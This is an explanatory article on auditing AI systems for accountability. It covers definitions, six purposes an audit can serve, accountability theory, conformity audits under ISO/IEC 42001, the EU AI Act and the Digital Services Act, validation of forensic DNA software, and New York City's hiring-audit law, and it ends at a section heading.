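# Auditing AI Systems for Accountability: Purposes, Methods and the Limits of Compliance Checklists

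## What an AI audit is and what it is for

An AI audit is an independent assessment of a particular artificial intelligence (AI) system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated expectations, with the aim of holding someone to account for what the system does. Auditors have examined software that screens job applicants, recommends videos, recognises faces and scores families for child-welfare agencies, as well as the large language models behind chatbots. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, a survey of the field, collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022. New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and independent auditors now have a key part in plans to rein in the most capable systems, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

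The term "AI audit" covers quite different activities. A conformity audit checks a system or an organisation against a written list of requirements in a law, a standard or a contract. Other audits begin with the people a system affects and examine what it does to them, who gains power through it, and whether anyone should be running it. Much of the dispute over AI auditing is about how far a conformity audit can answer those wider questions.

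### The definition, part by part

Birhane and colleagues define an audit as an "independent assessment of an identified audit target" that evaluates "articulated expectations" and has accountability as its aim, whether or not the auditor states it. Later work has adopted this definition, including *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of how auditors check software that interprets DNA evidence.

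Independence here means that the auditor is operationally separate from the team that engineered the system, though both may work for the same employer. How much separation is enough is a matter of judgement. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) argues that the value of an internal audit depends on the power and independence of the unit that conducts it. He suggests using "evaluation" or "assurance" instead of "audit" when a product team examines its own product.

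An audit must target something specific, such as a product, model, dataset, organisation or public programme. A study of fairness in a hypothetical model that the researchers created does not qualify. Birhane and colleagues accept substitutes when a company keeps its product closed. For instance, auditors of the exam-monitoring company Proctorio tested OpenCV, the open-source vision software its product uses. This is a reasonable second best, though a fault in a component may not appear in the same form in the finished product.

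An auditor also needs expectations to compare the system with. They can be as general as a set of ethical principles or as specific as the four-fifths rule. Under this US rule of thumb, a group's selection rate (the share of its members that a tool selects) is a warning sign if it falls below 80% of the highest group's rate. The expectations may come from a statute, or the auditor may argue for them on moral grounds.

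Finally, accountability separates an audit from research done out of curiosity. The findings must be meant to inform a consequential judgement about the technology. Birhane and colleagues used this test to exclude many abstract papers on fairness and safety, and to include investigations whose makers never used the word "audit".

*Auditing AI* (2026), an MIT Press book by eleven researchers, lawyers and policy specialists writing as the Marquand House Collective, offers a more recent definition. In the sentence Diakopoulos quotes, an audit is a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the core claims, expectations or standards that pertain to an AI system. The sentence emphasizes method and does not mention independence or accountability, although Diakopoulos also cites the book on why independence matters. It usefully adds claims to the criteria for an audit, so an auditor can hold a vendor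 to its own advertising.

Neither definition specifies how much the auditor gets to see, and people can mean nearly opposite things by "audit" in this respect. Danaé Metaxa, who co-wrote the book, describes AI audits in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026) as probing a system from the outside, typically without the company's consent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which concerns developers of the most capable general-purpose systems, includes "deep, secure access to non-public information" in its definition of an audit. A reader who knows only that a system was audited therefore knows very little about the evidence behind the verdict.

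### Evaluations, impact assessments, assurance and certificates

Several related practices share methods with auditing. In *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) warns that people use their names so interchangeably that the names risk losing their meaning.

A benchmark evaluation runs a model through a fixed set of test items and reports a score. It need not involve a system in use, and nobody has to answer for the result. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes one type of audit, the functional audit, as extending benchmarking to check whether a system keeps working as intended after deployment. A benchmark test can therefore become part of an audit when the auditor applies it to a named system, compares the score with what someone had a right to expect, and reports the result to people who might act on it.

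The organisation that builds or runs an AI system usually carries out the impact assessment itself. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) describes proposed laws that would make developers study the consequences of their own algorithms. These assessments can be valuable, and an auditor may later compare them with what happened, but they lack the independence that an audit requires.

"Assurance" is harder to define. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, take the term from accounting, where an audit checks a business's statements against its records and assurance also examines the processes that produced those records. They write that AI audits look for problems in a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, while assurance also examines processes, continues throughout the system's life and tries to help fix the problems. These distinctions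 are sharper than current usage, as Kim and colleagues partly concede. Other researchers call all of this an audit, and Birhane and colleagues expressly include audits before deployment. Brundage and colleagues use "assurance" to mean the degree of confidence that an audit's conclusions deserve.

Certification is a formal declaration that a system or organisation meets a standard, and an audit may supply the evidence for it. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, independent organisations designated by member states, called "notified bodies", assess certain high-risk systems. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes how these bodies examine a system's technical documentation and development procedures to determine whether it complies.

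### Six purposes, six different audits

People ask for AI audits for competing reasons. Bogen observes that commercial developers tend to see assessment as a voluntary way to manage business risk, while public-interest advocates want to understand a system's wider social effects and give regulators something to enforce. Bogen argues that each goal needs its own set of tools.

Suppose a city buys a tool that ranks 40,000 housing-benefit claims a year by how likely they are to contain fraud or error. Investigators open files on the 2,000 highest-ranked claims.

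The city's lawyers want proof that the tool complies with local rules. Suppose those rules require a written risk assessment, an official with the power to overrule the tool, and yearly figures on how often it selects men, women and members of each ethnic group. The auditor reads the assessment, interviews the official and recalculates the figures from the logs. The tool could pass every check even if its selections were no better than random.

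A neighbouring city considering the same product has another worry, which is whether the vendor's accuracy claims are true. The auditor tests those claims, preferably on the neighbouring city's own records, because its claimants may differ. Brundage and colleagues expect this kind of reassurance to matter commercially. A shared audit spares each buyer its own investigation, insurers get data they can use to price risk, and a company that relied on a credible audit has some evidence of reasonable care if it later ends up in court.

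The vendor's engineers want an audit to find faults they can fix. For example, the tool might fail to match payroll records for people with two surnames and push them up the ranking. To find such a fault and its cause, an auditor needs the data and probably the code. The report can be technical and need not be public.

Tenants' groups might want an audit that looks for harms nobody has listed. The auditor would spend more time with claimants and caseworkers than with the software, and might learn that the city suspends payments during investigations, so that families fall behind on rent even when investigators find nothing wrong. Selection rates would not reveal this harm. Bogen similarly argues that red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to provoke bad outputs, needs a broad mix of testers with freedom to explore when the goal is to find unforeseen harms, but may benefit most from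 specialists and a set protocol when the goal is to test a particular safeguard.

An audit for a court or regulator must be narrow. If a claimant with two surnames sues, her lawyer needs to establish a specific pattern of facts about a specific version of the tool, using a method that the city's experts cannot easily discredit. Metaxa described a similar real request to Penn Engineering. A human-rights lawyer was negotiating a settlement with a social media platform whose content filters allegedly discriminated against some users. The platform told him that it could neither reduce the bias nor track any improvement. Metaxa confirmed that improvement was possible and described the evaluations he should demand to see over time.

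The city council may have the more basic question of whether to use the tool at all. Suppose investigators find overpayments in 300 of the 2,000 top-ranked files, and in 240 of another 2,000 files chosen at random. The tool has found 60 more cases than random selection, but investigators have still examined 1,700 households without finding an overpayment. An audit can establish those numbers, but the council has to decide whether they justify the licence fee or the intrusion. The book *Auditing AI* gives the real example of LYFT (Life Years from Transplant), a system for ranking patients for kidney transplants. According to HASTAC's review of the book, also titled *Auditing AI*, audits measured disparities by age, gender, geography and race, which forced an argument about who deserves the chance to live longer.

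One report is unlikely to serve all these readers. If the city commissions only the conformity audit, it will learn nothing about the rent arrears and may well miss the fault with surnames too, because its yearly figures don't group people by surname.

### Why an audit does not hold anyone to account

In political science, accountability is a relation between parties. In Mark Bovens's account, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, which can question them and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, a regulator or a manager. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) breaks this definition into separate conditions and notes that the actor's obligation can be formal or informal. *A relationship and not a thing* adds the public as a third party, often with courts as arbiters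 when people contest a harm.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds all the parts of accountability in the Magna Carta of 1215. The charter set up a body of 25 barons, let any four of them bring a grievance to the king and demand redress, and allowed the whole body to enforce its terms by arms. Kun holds that this last power, the power to sanction, is necessary for accountability.

On this account, an auditor only supplies the forum with information. An example is what *Opening AI's Black Box* calls one of the earliest known AI audits, which examined SABRE, the computer system American Airlines built for travel agents to book flights. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from the search results and compiled data to show the pattern. In 1983 the US Civil Aeronautics Board investigated. American's president, Robert Crandall, testified that preferential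 display of its flights was the "competitive raison d'etre" of the system. The Board eventually banned what it called display bias. The rivals had done the auditing, but holding American accountable required the Board, which had the power to question Crandall and change the rules.

The same holds for the city's benefit tool. The affected claimants have no forum in which to use the report on surnames if it goes only to the vendor under a confidentiality clause, but they may have one if it goes to a council committee that can cancel the contract. It also matters who has to answer, since the vendor wrote the software and the city chose to suspend the payments. Birhane and colleagues found that only some audits lead to the intended accountability. Some do harm instead. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* warns of "audit washing", in which a weak audit lends credibility to an inadequate system.

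### Where AI auditing came from

AI auditing has three main ancestors, and they disagree about whom an auditor works for.

One precursor of the AI audit is the campaign against racial discrimination in the United States. In *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) trace it to the 1940s and 1950s, when civic organisations and researchers documented discrimination that civil-rights statutes did not yet forbid. Residents often collected the data themselves, on the theory that people trust and act on what they find out first-hand. In the 1970s the federal housing department sponsored large audits in which testers of different races sought homes, and the results influenced national policy. Social scientists later moved towards sending fictitious applications by post or online, which gave them tighter control and larger samples. Vecchione and colleagues think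 the field lost something when the communities that suffered discrimination stopped taking part in the research.

Financial auditing contributed the model of a professional auditor with access to the client's records. A company under financial audit must hand over its data, which Metaxa considers the key difference from AI audits as usually conducted. Verma and colleagues draw on the accounting scholar Michael Power, who describes auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". Auditors and organisations have to negotiate what counts as acceptable evidence, then create the conditions that produce it. In AI, that negotiation is far from complete because developers document their work inconsistently and auditors lack standard tools and measures.

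The habit of searching a design for ways it could fail before it hurts someone comes from safety engineering. Birhane and colleagues trace internal auditing at AI companies to regulated industries such as aerospace, medical devices and finance. Brundage and colleagues point out that outside scrutiny of many technologies began only after major disasters. Matias (2026), in *Book: Auditing AI*, recalls that it took decades of popular pressure, business innovation, regulation and science to rebuild trust in industrial food.

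### The four stages of an audit

Birhane and colleagues divide the work into four stages, though not every audit passes through all of them.

1. **Discovering harms.** The auditor works out what to audit for: which system, which people it may hurt, and how.
2. **Setting standards.** The auditor states what the system ought to do, whether as a principle or as a numerical threshold.
3. **Analysing performance.** The auditor gathers evidence, by measurement, interviews or other means, and compares it with the standard.
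4. **Communicating results.** The auditor takes the findings to those who can use them, and may campaign for a response.

Other schemes divide the process into more stages. Kun's has seven, with data gathering as a separate stage and communication kept apart from advocacy. An audit can take place before a system is released, during a gradual rollout, or after people have come to depend on it.

In a conformity audit, someone else has usually done most of the first two stages. If a rule requires selection rates by sex and ethnic group, the people who wrote it have already decided which harms count, and the auditor of the benefit tool who follows it to the letter will start at the analysis. This makes the audit cheaper and easier to repeat, but the quality of the result then depends heavily on people who wrote the rule, perhaps years earlier, without having seen the tool.

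### Three kinds of auditor

An in-house auditor works for the organisation that built or uses the system, but separately from the team that built it. A contracted auditor is from outside the organisation and audits under an agreement with it. An uninvited auditor, such as a journalist, a researcher or a campaign group, has no such agreement. In-house and contracted auditors can often see records that uninvited auditors cannot, but they have less freedom. Uninvited auditors choose their own questions, but they struggle to get data, and companies may retaliate against them or attack their methods.

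Published work more often uses the terms "internal" and "external" auditors, but papers define them differently. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor working under contract internal, including the independent firms that large online platforms must engage under the EU's Digital Services Act. Verma and colleagues use "internal" only for an organisation's own audit team, and "external" for hired firms, notified bodies, researchers and civil-society groups. An accountancy firm that audits a platform for a fee is therefore internal in the first paper and external in the second. When Verma and colleagues write that external audits produce objective reports, their claim covers paid firms as well as uninvited critics, which a reader using Birhane and colleagues' definition would miss.

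## How a conformity audit works and what it can establish

A conformity auditor has to interpret a good deal to get from a written requirement to a signed opinion, because laws and standards rarely specify what counts as evidence. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) describe a procedure for the whole process, which they call the "criterion audit" and modelled on financial auditing. All of them worked for BABL AI, a company that sells AI audits, so they know the practical difficulties and also have a commercial interest in the market.

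Lam and colleagues define a criterion audit as an independent external evaluation that determines whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a "normative framework", such as a law or a standard. They require public, standardised criteria, accredited training for auditors, and publication of at least part of the results. The training requirement is still mostly an aspiration, since they concede that auditors largely learn on the job.

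### From a requirement to an opinion

In the earlier example of the housing-benefit tool, the city's rules require a written risk assessment, an official with the power to overrule the tool, and yearly selection figures by sex and ethnic group.

The auditor first learns from a questionnaire or interviews how the tool works and how the city uses it. The auditor then has to turn each rule into one or more criteria, which are conditions an auditor can observe or verify and answer with a clear yes or no. "An official with the power to overrule the tool" is too loose to be a criterion. The auditor might split it into three: the city has named the official, a written policy defines the official's duties, and records show that the official has carried them out. Lam and colleagues wrote nearly the same three criteria for New York City's hiring-audit law and added that the responsible party must have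 influence over changes to the product.

Even calculating selection rates requires interpretation, because the auditor has to know whether "selected" means that the tool ranked a claim in the top 2,000 or that an investigator opened the file. A tool can look fair on one measure and unfair on the other. For hiring tools, Lam and colleagues' criteria require a company to justify this kind of choice, such as whether to count interviews or hires.

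Next, the city submits its evidence. The auditor reads it, asks for whatever is missing, interviews staff and forms a provisional view on each criterion. The auditor then tries to verify the evidence. Auditors of large online platforms have worked under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than auditing financial accounts. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard's techniques: inspecting records or code, watching staff carry out a procedure, questioning people who know the system, getting confirmation from third parties, and independently repeating a procedure.

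Auditors can rarely check every case, so they often test a sample. Suppose the city claims that its official reviews all 2,000 top-ranked claims before an investigation begins. The auditor draws 25 files at random and finds a signed review in each. If 10% of the files lacked a review, a sample of 25 would include none of those files about 7% of the time (0.9^25 ≈ 0.07). If 3% lacked one, this would happen almost half the time. A clean sample is therefore good evidence against widespread failure but not against occasional failure. It also shows only that someone signed the sampled reviews, so an official who approved each ranking in a few seconds would pass.

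Finally, the auditor judges each criterion and issues an overall opinion. Lam and colleagues want the published report to show the result for every criterion as well as the overall outcome, which a certificate then records. Financial auditors choose among four standard opinions, including a "disclaimer of opinion", in which the auditor declines to reach a conclusion and must explain why. The report should also state the level of assurance. "Reasonable" assurance takes more evidence than "limited" assurance, but neither is a guarantee.

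An auditor can either test the system, which is called direct assessment, or check the quality of the company's own tests, which is called indirect verification. Lam and colleagues built their procedure on indirect verification because it costs less for companies with many systems, and because auditors who run their own tests have difficulty judging how rigorous those tests were. They accept that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. For the benefits tool, indirect verification could establish that the vendor calculated its figures correctly from suitable data. It would reveal the fault that moves people with two surnames up the ranking only if the vendor had looked for such faults or the auditor thought to ask about them.

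### Certifying a management system: ISO/IEC 42001

Some conformity audits examine how an organisation manages AI in general. The main international standard for this is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit itself, and correct the failures it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out. An outside certification body reviews the documents and checks whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, and the certification body normally returns every year during that period.

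The standard sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum disparity between groups, so the vendor of the benefits tool could earn a certificate by showing that it has a sound process for testing its products and follows it. Kim and colleagues class ISO/IEC 42001 with guidance that organisations mainly use to govern themselves. A certificate is decent evidence that somebody in the company is responsible for AI risk and has a routine for dealing with it, which a buyer may reasonably want to know, but it is weak evidence about any one product.

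### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires each system it classes as high-risk to meet standards in areas including risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. The European Union's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024) sets out who does the assessment, and its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the dates.

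| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses conformity | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face identification | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers, if it has fully applied official European standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems for hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
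| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts | Depends on the safety law for that product | 2 August 2028 |

The original dates were 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. Legislators moved them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

For most of the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act, nobody outside the company has to check a system before it goes on sale. The provider verifies its own quality management, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process matches the documentation. This is not an independent audit unless the people doing it are separate from the engineering team. According to the Act's preamble, legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had little experience of these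 risks. The European Commission can later extend outside assessment to other uses.

The new rules do not cover systems already on the market when they start to apply, unless the design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the benefits tool counts as high-risk, the city could use it until then without a conformity assessment, as long as the vendor did not change the design significantly. Once a system has been assessed, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that result from the system's continued learning do not if the provider planned for them and assessed them in advance.

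### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

Holznagel (2025) explains in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess their compliance. They must give the auditor all relevant data and publish the report. The audited duties range from writing intelligible terms of service to assessing "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or to children. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must recommend improvements unless the opinion is "positive".

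Nineteen services published their first audit reports in late 2024. Nearly all contained negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. KPMG, which itself audits platforms under the Act, reports in its *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) that positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% the following year and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. These percentages don't show whether the platforms improved or whether auditors and platforms settled on convenient readings of the law.

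Reviews of the auditors' methods give some reason to suspect that auditors chose convenient interpretations. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined the reports on all 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices. Other reviewers have traced such problems to particular steps of the audit.

The weaknesses began with the criteria. Holznagel found that EY, the accountancy firm that audited Facebook, had mostly copied the words of the law and added the platform's own definitions. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. The law requires platforms to handle complaints in a timely way, which Meta took to mean 72 hours. It also requires them to suspend users who "frequently" post plainly illegal content. Meta set the threshold at seven violations in a year and the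 penalty at a 24-hour block. Holznagel found no instance of EY calling one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

The same habit affected the protection of children. The Act bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Solarova and colleagues compared the audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found that for Meta's two platforms "reasonable certainty" meant the age the user had stated, so a 13-year-old who entered 19 would count as an adult.

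Testing also varied, even for the same duty. The Act entitles users to change how a platform recommends content to them. EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after a change of settings, while for Facebook and Instagram it confirmed that the setting existed and was easy to reach. KPMG reported that it could not get enough evidence on whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the period. Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while other platforms received positive ones based on vaguer claims. This gives auditors an unfortunate incentive to be vague, since being frank makes the client look worse. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* reports that auditors found all eight platforms compliant on disclosure of influencers' paid posts, although they had interpreted the duty differently.

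Auditors also left large gaps. Holznagel lists 14 provisions on which EY gave no conclusion for Facebook and six that KPMG skipped for TikTok. The auditors said the Commission was already investigating and might find contrary evidence. He sees no basis in Article 37 for skipping these provisions, and doing so leaves the duties most in doubt without an audit conclusion. EY's report on YouTube also disclaimed any form of assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", a considerable omission for a service that runs on recommendations.

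These reviews mainly cover the first round of audits and rely on public versions of the reports, so they may miss better tests recorded in confidential annexes. FTI Consulting's first-round audit of X showed that the regime can produce sharper results. FTI used readability tests to judge X's terms of service. It also reported seeing no evidence that X had done its risk assessments robustly, rather than skipping them because of the Commission's investigation. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) recounts that X then replaced FTI with another firm.

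### The case for conformity audits

A defender of conformity auditing could fairly answer that FTI and EY worked under the same law, so the remedy is better criteria and more demanding auditors. The method has advantages that a freer investigation would lack.

One advantage of a conformity audit is that a company can know the criteria before it builds a system. An investigator who chooses the standard after seeing the product may be perceptive but may also be arbitrary, and the company can object that it wasn't told the standard in advance. Shared criteria also make results comparable. If 30 cities have their benefits tools audited against the same definition of "selected", a council can see whether its tool is worse than most. Kim and colleagues add that many organisations lack the means to design their own assessment and would benefit from a standard one.

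Conformity audits are also practical for organisations that use many algorithms. Lam and colleagues point out that an organisation may rely on dozens or even hundreds. Investigative journalists and academics will not study each one, but a trained auditor with a fixed procedure can work through them. Conformity audits also cover what outsiders cannot see. Although Solarova and colleagues want more testing of platforms with simulated users, they say that conventional audits remain essential for checking security practices, internal governance and other organisational duties.

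Lastly, the auditor signs the opinion. A regulator or a court can ask the auditor why they judged a criterion to be met, and another auditor can repeat the work. In the DSA audits, for example, outsiders know about Meta's 72 hours and seven violations because the audit reports had to record them, and critics can show exactly where EY was too trusting because EY wrote down what it had inspected.

Lam and colleagues warn that an audit will be ineffective if the requirements are too broad, and may become a checklist exercise if they are too restrictive.

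### Power's objection: auditing the controls

Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits have limits beyond poor drafting. Large organisations are too complex for an outsider to examine directly, so auditors examine the organisation's own systems of control. The organisation learns what auditors look for and builds controls that leave a good paper trail. Audits can then become more elaborate without anyone learning more about how well a hospital treats its patients or a school teaches its students. When something goes wrong, people usually call for more auditing. Lam and colleagues cite one result that Power called a "regress of mistrust", in which people shift their trust from the organisation to its auditors and then want someone to audit the auditors. They propose public disclosure as a partial remedy.

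Much of current practice fits this description. ISO/IEC 42001 is by design a standard for systems of control. When EY audited YouTube's assessment of its systemic risks, it inspected the scoring criteria and thresholds YouTube had used, but Holznagel found no sign that EY had assessed the risks itself.

Still, checking controls is often sensible, because a working control may catch faults that arise after a test of outcomes is done. With a reliable way for claimants to report mistaken rankings, the city might have discovered the surname problem itself. The objection applies when nobody checks whether the control improves the outcome, and Power claims that auditors tend to end up not checking.

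### A test case: software that matches DNA

The forensic study *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* is a useful test of Power's argument because the audits it examines did measure outcomes. Probabilistic genotyping software compares a DNA sample from a crime scene, often a mixture from several people, with a suspect's profile. It reports a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unknown person did instead. The result also depends on the analyst's estimate of how many people's DNA is in the mixture.

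A US forensic laboratory must test the software before using it in casework, and a national standard, ASB 018, has covered these tests since 2020. They are mainly meant to establish the range of samples for which the software is reliable in that laboratory. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the laboratory's range. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted the software's compliance with standards in favour of admitting the evidence.

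ASB 018 requires laboratories to "address" four measures: accuracy, sensitivity (how well the software detects true contributors), specificity (how well it excludes everyone else) and precision (how closely repeated runs agree). They must include samples that represent their casework, evaluate the analyst's inputs, and "consider" what happens when the analyst misjudges the number of contributors.

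The researchers extracted every requirement containing the word "shall", read each one as permissively as possible, and searched each of five laboratory reports for a passage that could satisfy it. For the rule on representative samples, they accepted a statement that the software was fit for its intended purpose in the laboratory. All five reports passed. Three of them predated the standard, so those laboratories could have complied without changing anything.

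Yet none of the five used the failures it observed to rule out any type of DNA sample. In New York City's 2021 report, analysts had underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the software had missed true contributors in several such cases. The laboratory could have restricted the software's use on five-person mixtures. Instead, for some of the false results it reported, it wrote that a trained analyst would recognise and correct the problem, but it had not tested whether analysts do. When measuring sensitivity and specificity, the Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories gave the software the true number of contributors, which no analyst knows in a real case. Maryland found false negative rates of up to 16% and concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but it had not stated what it expected.

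The wording of the standard allowed all this. It defines validation in terms of "predetermined specifications" and presents finding the system's "limitations" as a goal, but it never requires a laboratory to write down either. A compliant audit can help get a result admitted in court without answering a question the judge may have, such as whether the software can be trusted on a degraded mixture of four people's DNA.

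The researchers chose the lenient reading to find out what the standard permits, and an accreditation body might be stricter. They also had only five reports out of perhaps 100, all on one program, STRmix, whose developers supply a reporting template. So the study shows that an audit can comply with the standard and still fail to serve its purpose, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

It supports Power in part. The standard could lend authority to what laboratories were already doing and reassure a court. But the laboratories did more than check paperwork. They ran the software and counted its errors, but set no limit on how many were acceptable. An audit that measures outcomes can fail in this way too, if no rule requires the auditor to decide beforehand what result would be unacceptable. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* recommends requiring that decision while letting the laboratory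 choose the threshold. A laboratory might then commit, before testing, to a false positive rate of no more than one in 1,000 for three-person mixtures, and to not using the software on any type of sample that exceeds it.

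## New York City's hiring-audit law as a test case

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to measure how their hiring software affects different groups of applicants. Like the forensic standard ASB 018, it sets no limit on how bad the results may be. The city council passed the law in 2021, and when it took effect on 5 July 2023, New York became the first jurisdiction to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Employers have to publish the results, so researchers have since checked the audits, interviewed the auditors and counted the employers that posted no results. New York State has also audited the city's enforcement.

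The law has worked badly because of how the city drafted it, how auditors measure bias under it, and how the city enforces it. A legislature that wanted to copy the law would need a different remedy for each problem.

### What employers have to do

The law covers any "automated employment decision tool" that an employer uses to choose among candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. The statute, as the labour-law blog OnLabor quotes it, defines this as a process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. To qualify, the process has to produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that the employer uses to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

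The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had to decide how much assistance is substantial. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. For example, software that scores CVs is covered if a recruiter gives the score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each, but not if all three have equal weight.

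An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it will use the tool to assess them and which characteristics the tool evaluates. Candidates can ask for a different process, but the employer must offer one only if another law, such as disability law, requires it. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. These duties apply to employers and employment agencies, not to the vendors that build the tools.

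### Selection rates, scoring rates and impact ratios

The audit can be a short calculation. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate results for each sex and each race or ethnicity category that employers report to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination. The auditor must also cover combinations of these categories, such as Asian women.

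Suppose a tool screens 200 men and 100 women, and advances 100 of the men and 45 of the women. A group's selection rate is the share of its members that the tool advances, so the rates are 0.50 for men and 0.45 for women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so the men's ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90.

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. The auditor of such a tool calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample. If the tool had scored the same 300 people, 150 would be above the median. If those 150 were 104 men and 46 women, the scoring rates would be 0.52 for men and 0.46 for women, and the women's impact ratio would be 0.88.

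Both ratios are above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Federal agencies put the rule into their hiring guidelines in 1978, and the EEOC calls it "merely a rule of thumb". Local Law 144 never mentions it. According to the city's guidance, an employer does not have to act on the results of an audit, even by withdrawing a tool found to have a disparate impact. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 for Black applicants and comply fully with Local Law 144, although federal and state discrimination law would still apply.

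### Drafting: who decides whether the law applies

The department changed the definition of a covered tool as it wrote its rules. It published drafts in September and December 2022 and the final version in April 2023. Companies used the consultation to argue for a narrow reading. Criteria, which sells pre-employment tests, warned in its comments on the city's *Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* that an employer could be fined for giving an accountant a maths test.

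For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts during the law's first seven months. They conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the law's definition of covered tools until most companies considered their own exempt. The last revision widened the definition in the December draft, according to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*. But Groves and colleagues point out that the final text excludes any model whose weights someone set by hand, even if the purpose was to discriminate.

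Groves and colleagues also know of no product that replaces human decisions entirely, so whether the law applies depends on the words "substantially assist". That phrase describes how an employer uses a tool, which outsiders cannot see. The law may therefore require an audit from only one of two employers that lease the same model from the same vendor.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested what a job seeker could find out. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job-site profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. They confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (5%) had posted an audit. Only 11 employers in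 the whole sample had posted both documents.

The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer with no report on its website might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool is out of scope. It might also still be looking for an auditor, have posted the report where nobody can find it, or have chosen to hide a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that completed their survey, 23 replied that the law did not apply to them, and nobody outside those companies could check. The sample leans towards employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so the rate could be different for shops or warehouses. But the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body whose staff worked on the interview study, could identify only around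 20 employers in the city that had published an audit.

The lack of a pass mark also gives employers a reason not to publish their audit results. A published ratio below 0.8 may help the EEOC or a rejected applicant build a case, and no federal body has promised to protect employers who disclose one. The largest fine for a single continuing violation is $547,500 a year, while a federal discrimination suit can cost far more. Several auditors told the interviewers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. They could not establish why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

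Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. They also suggest setting a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. A tool with a ratio of 0.3 would then no longer comply, but auditors and their clients would have a reason to choose whichever data meet the minimum, a practice researchers call "discrimination-hacking".

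### Measurement: what 116 audits reported

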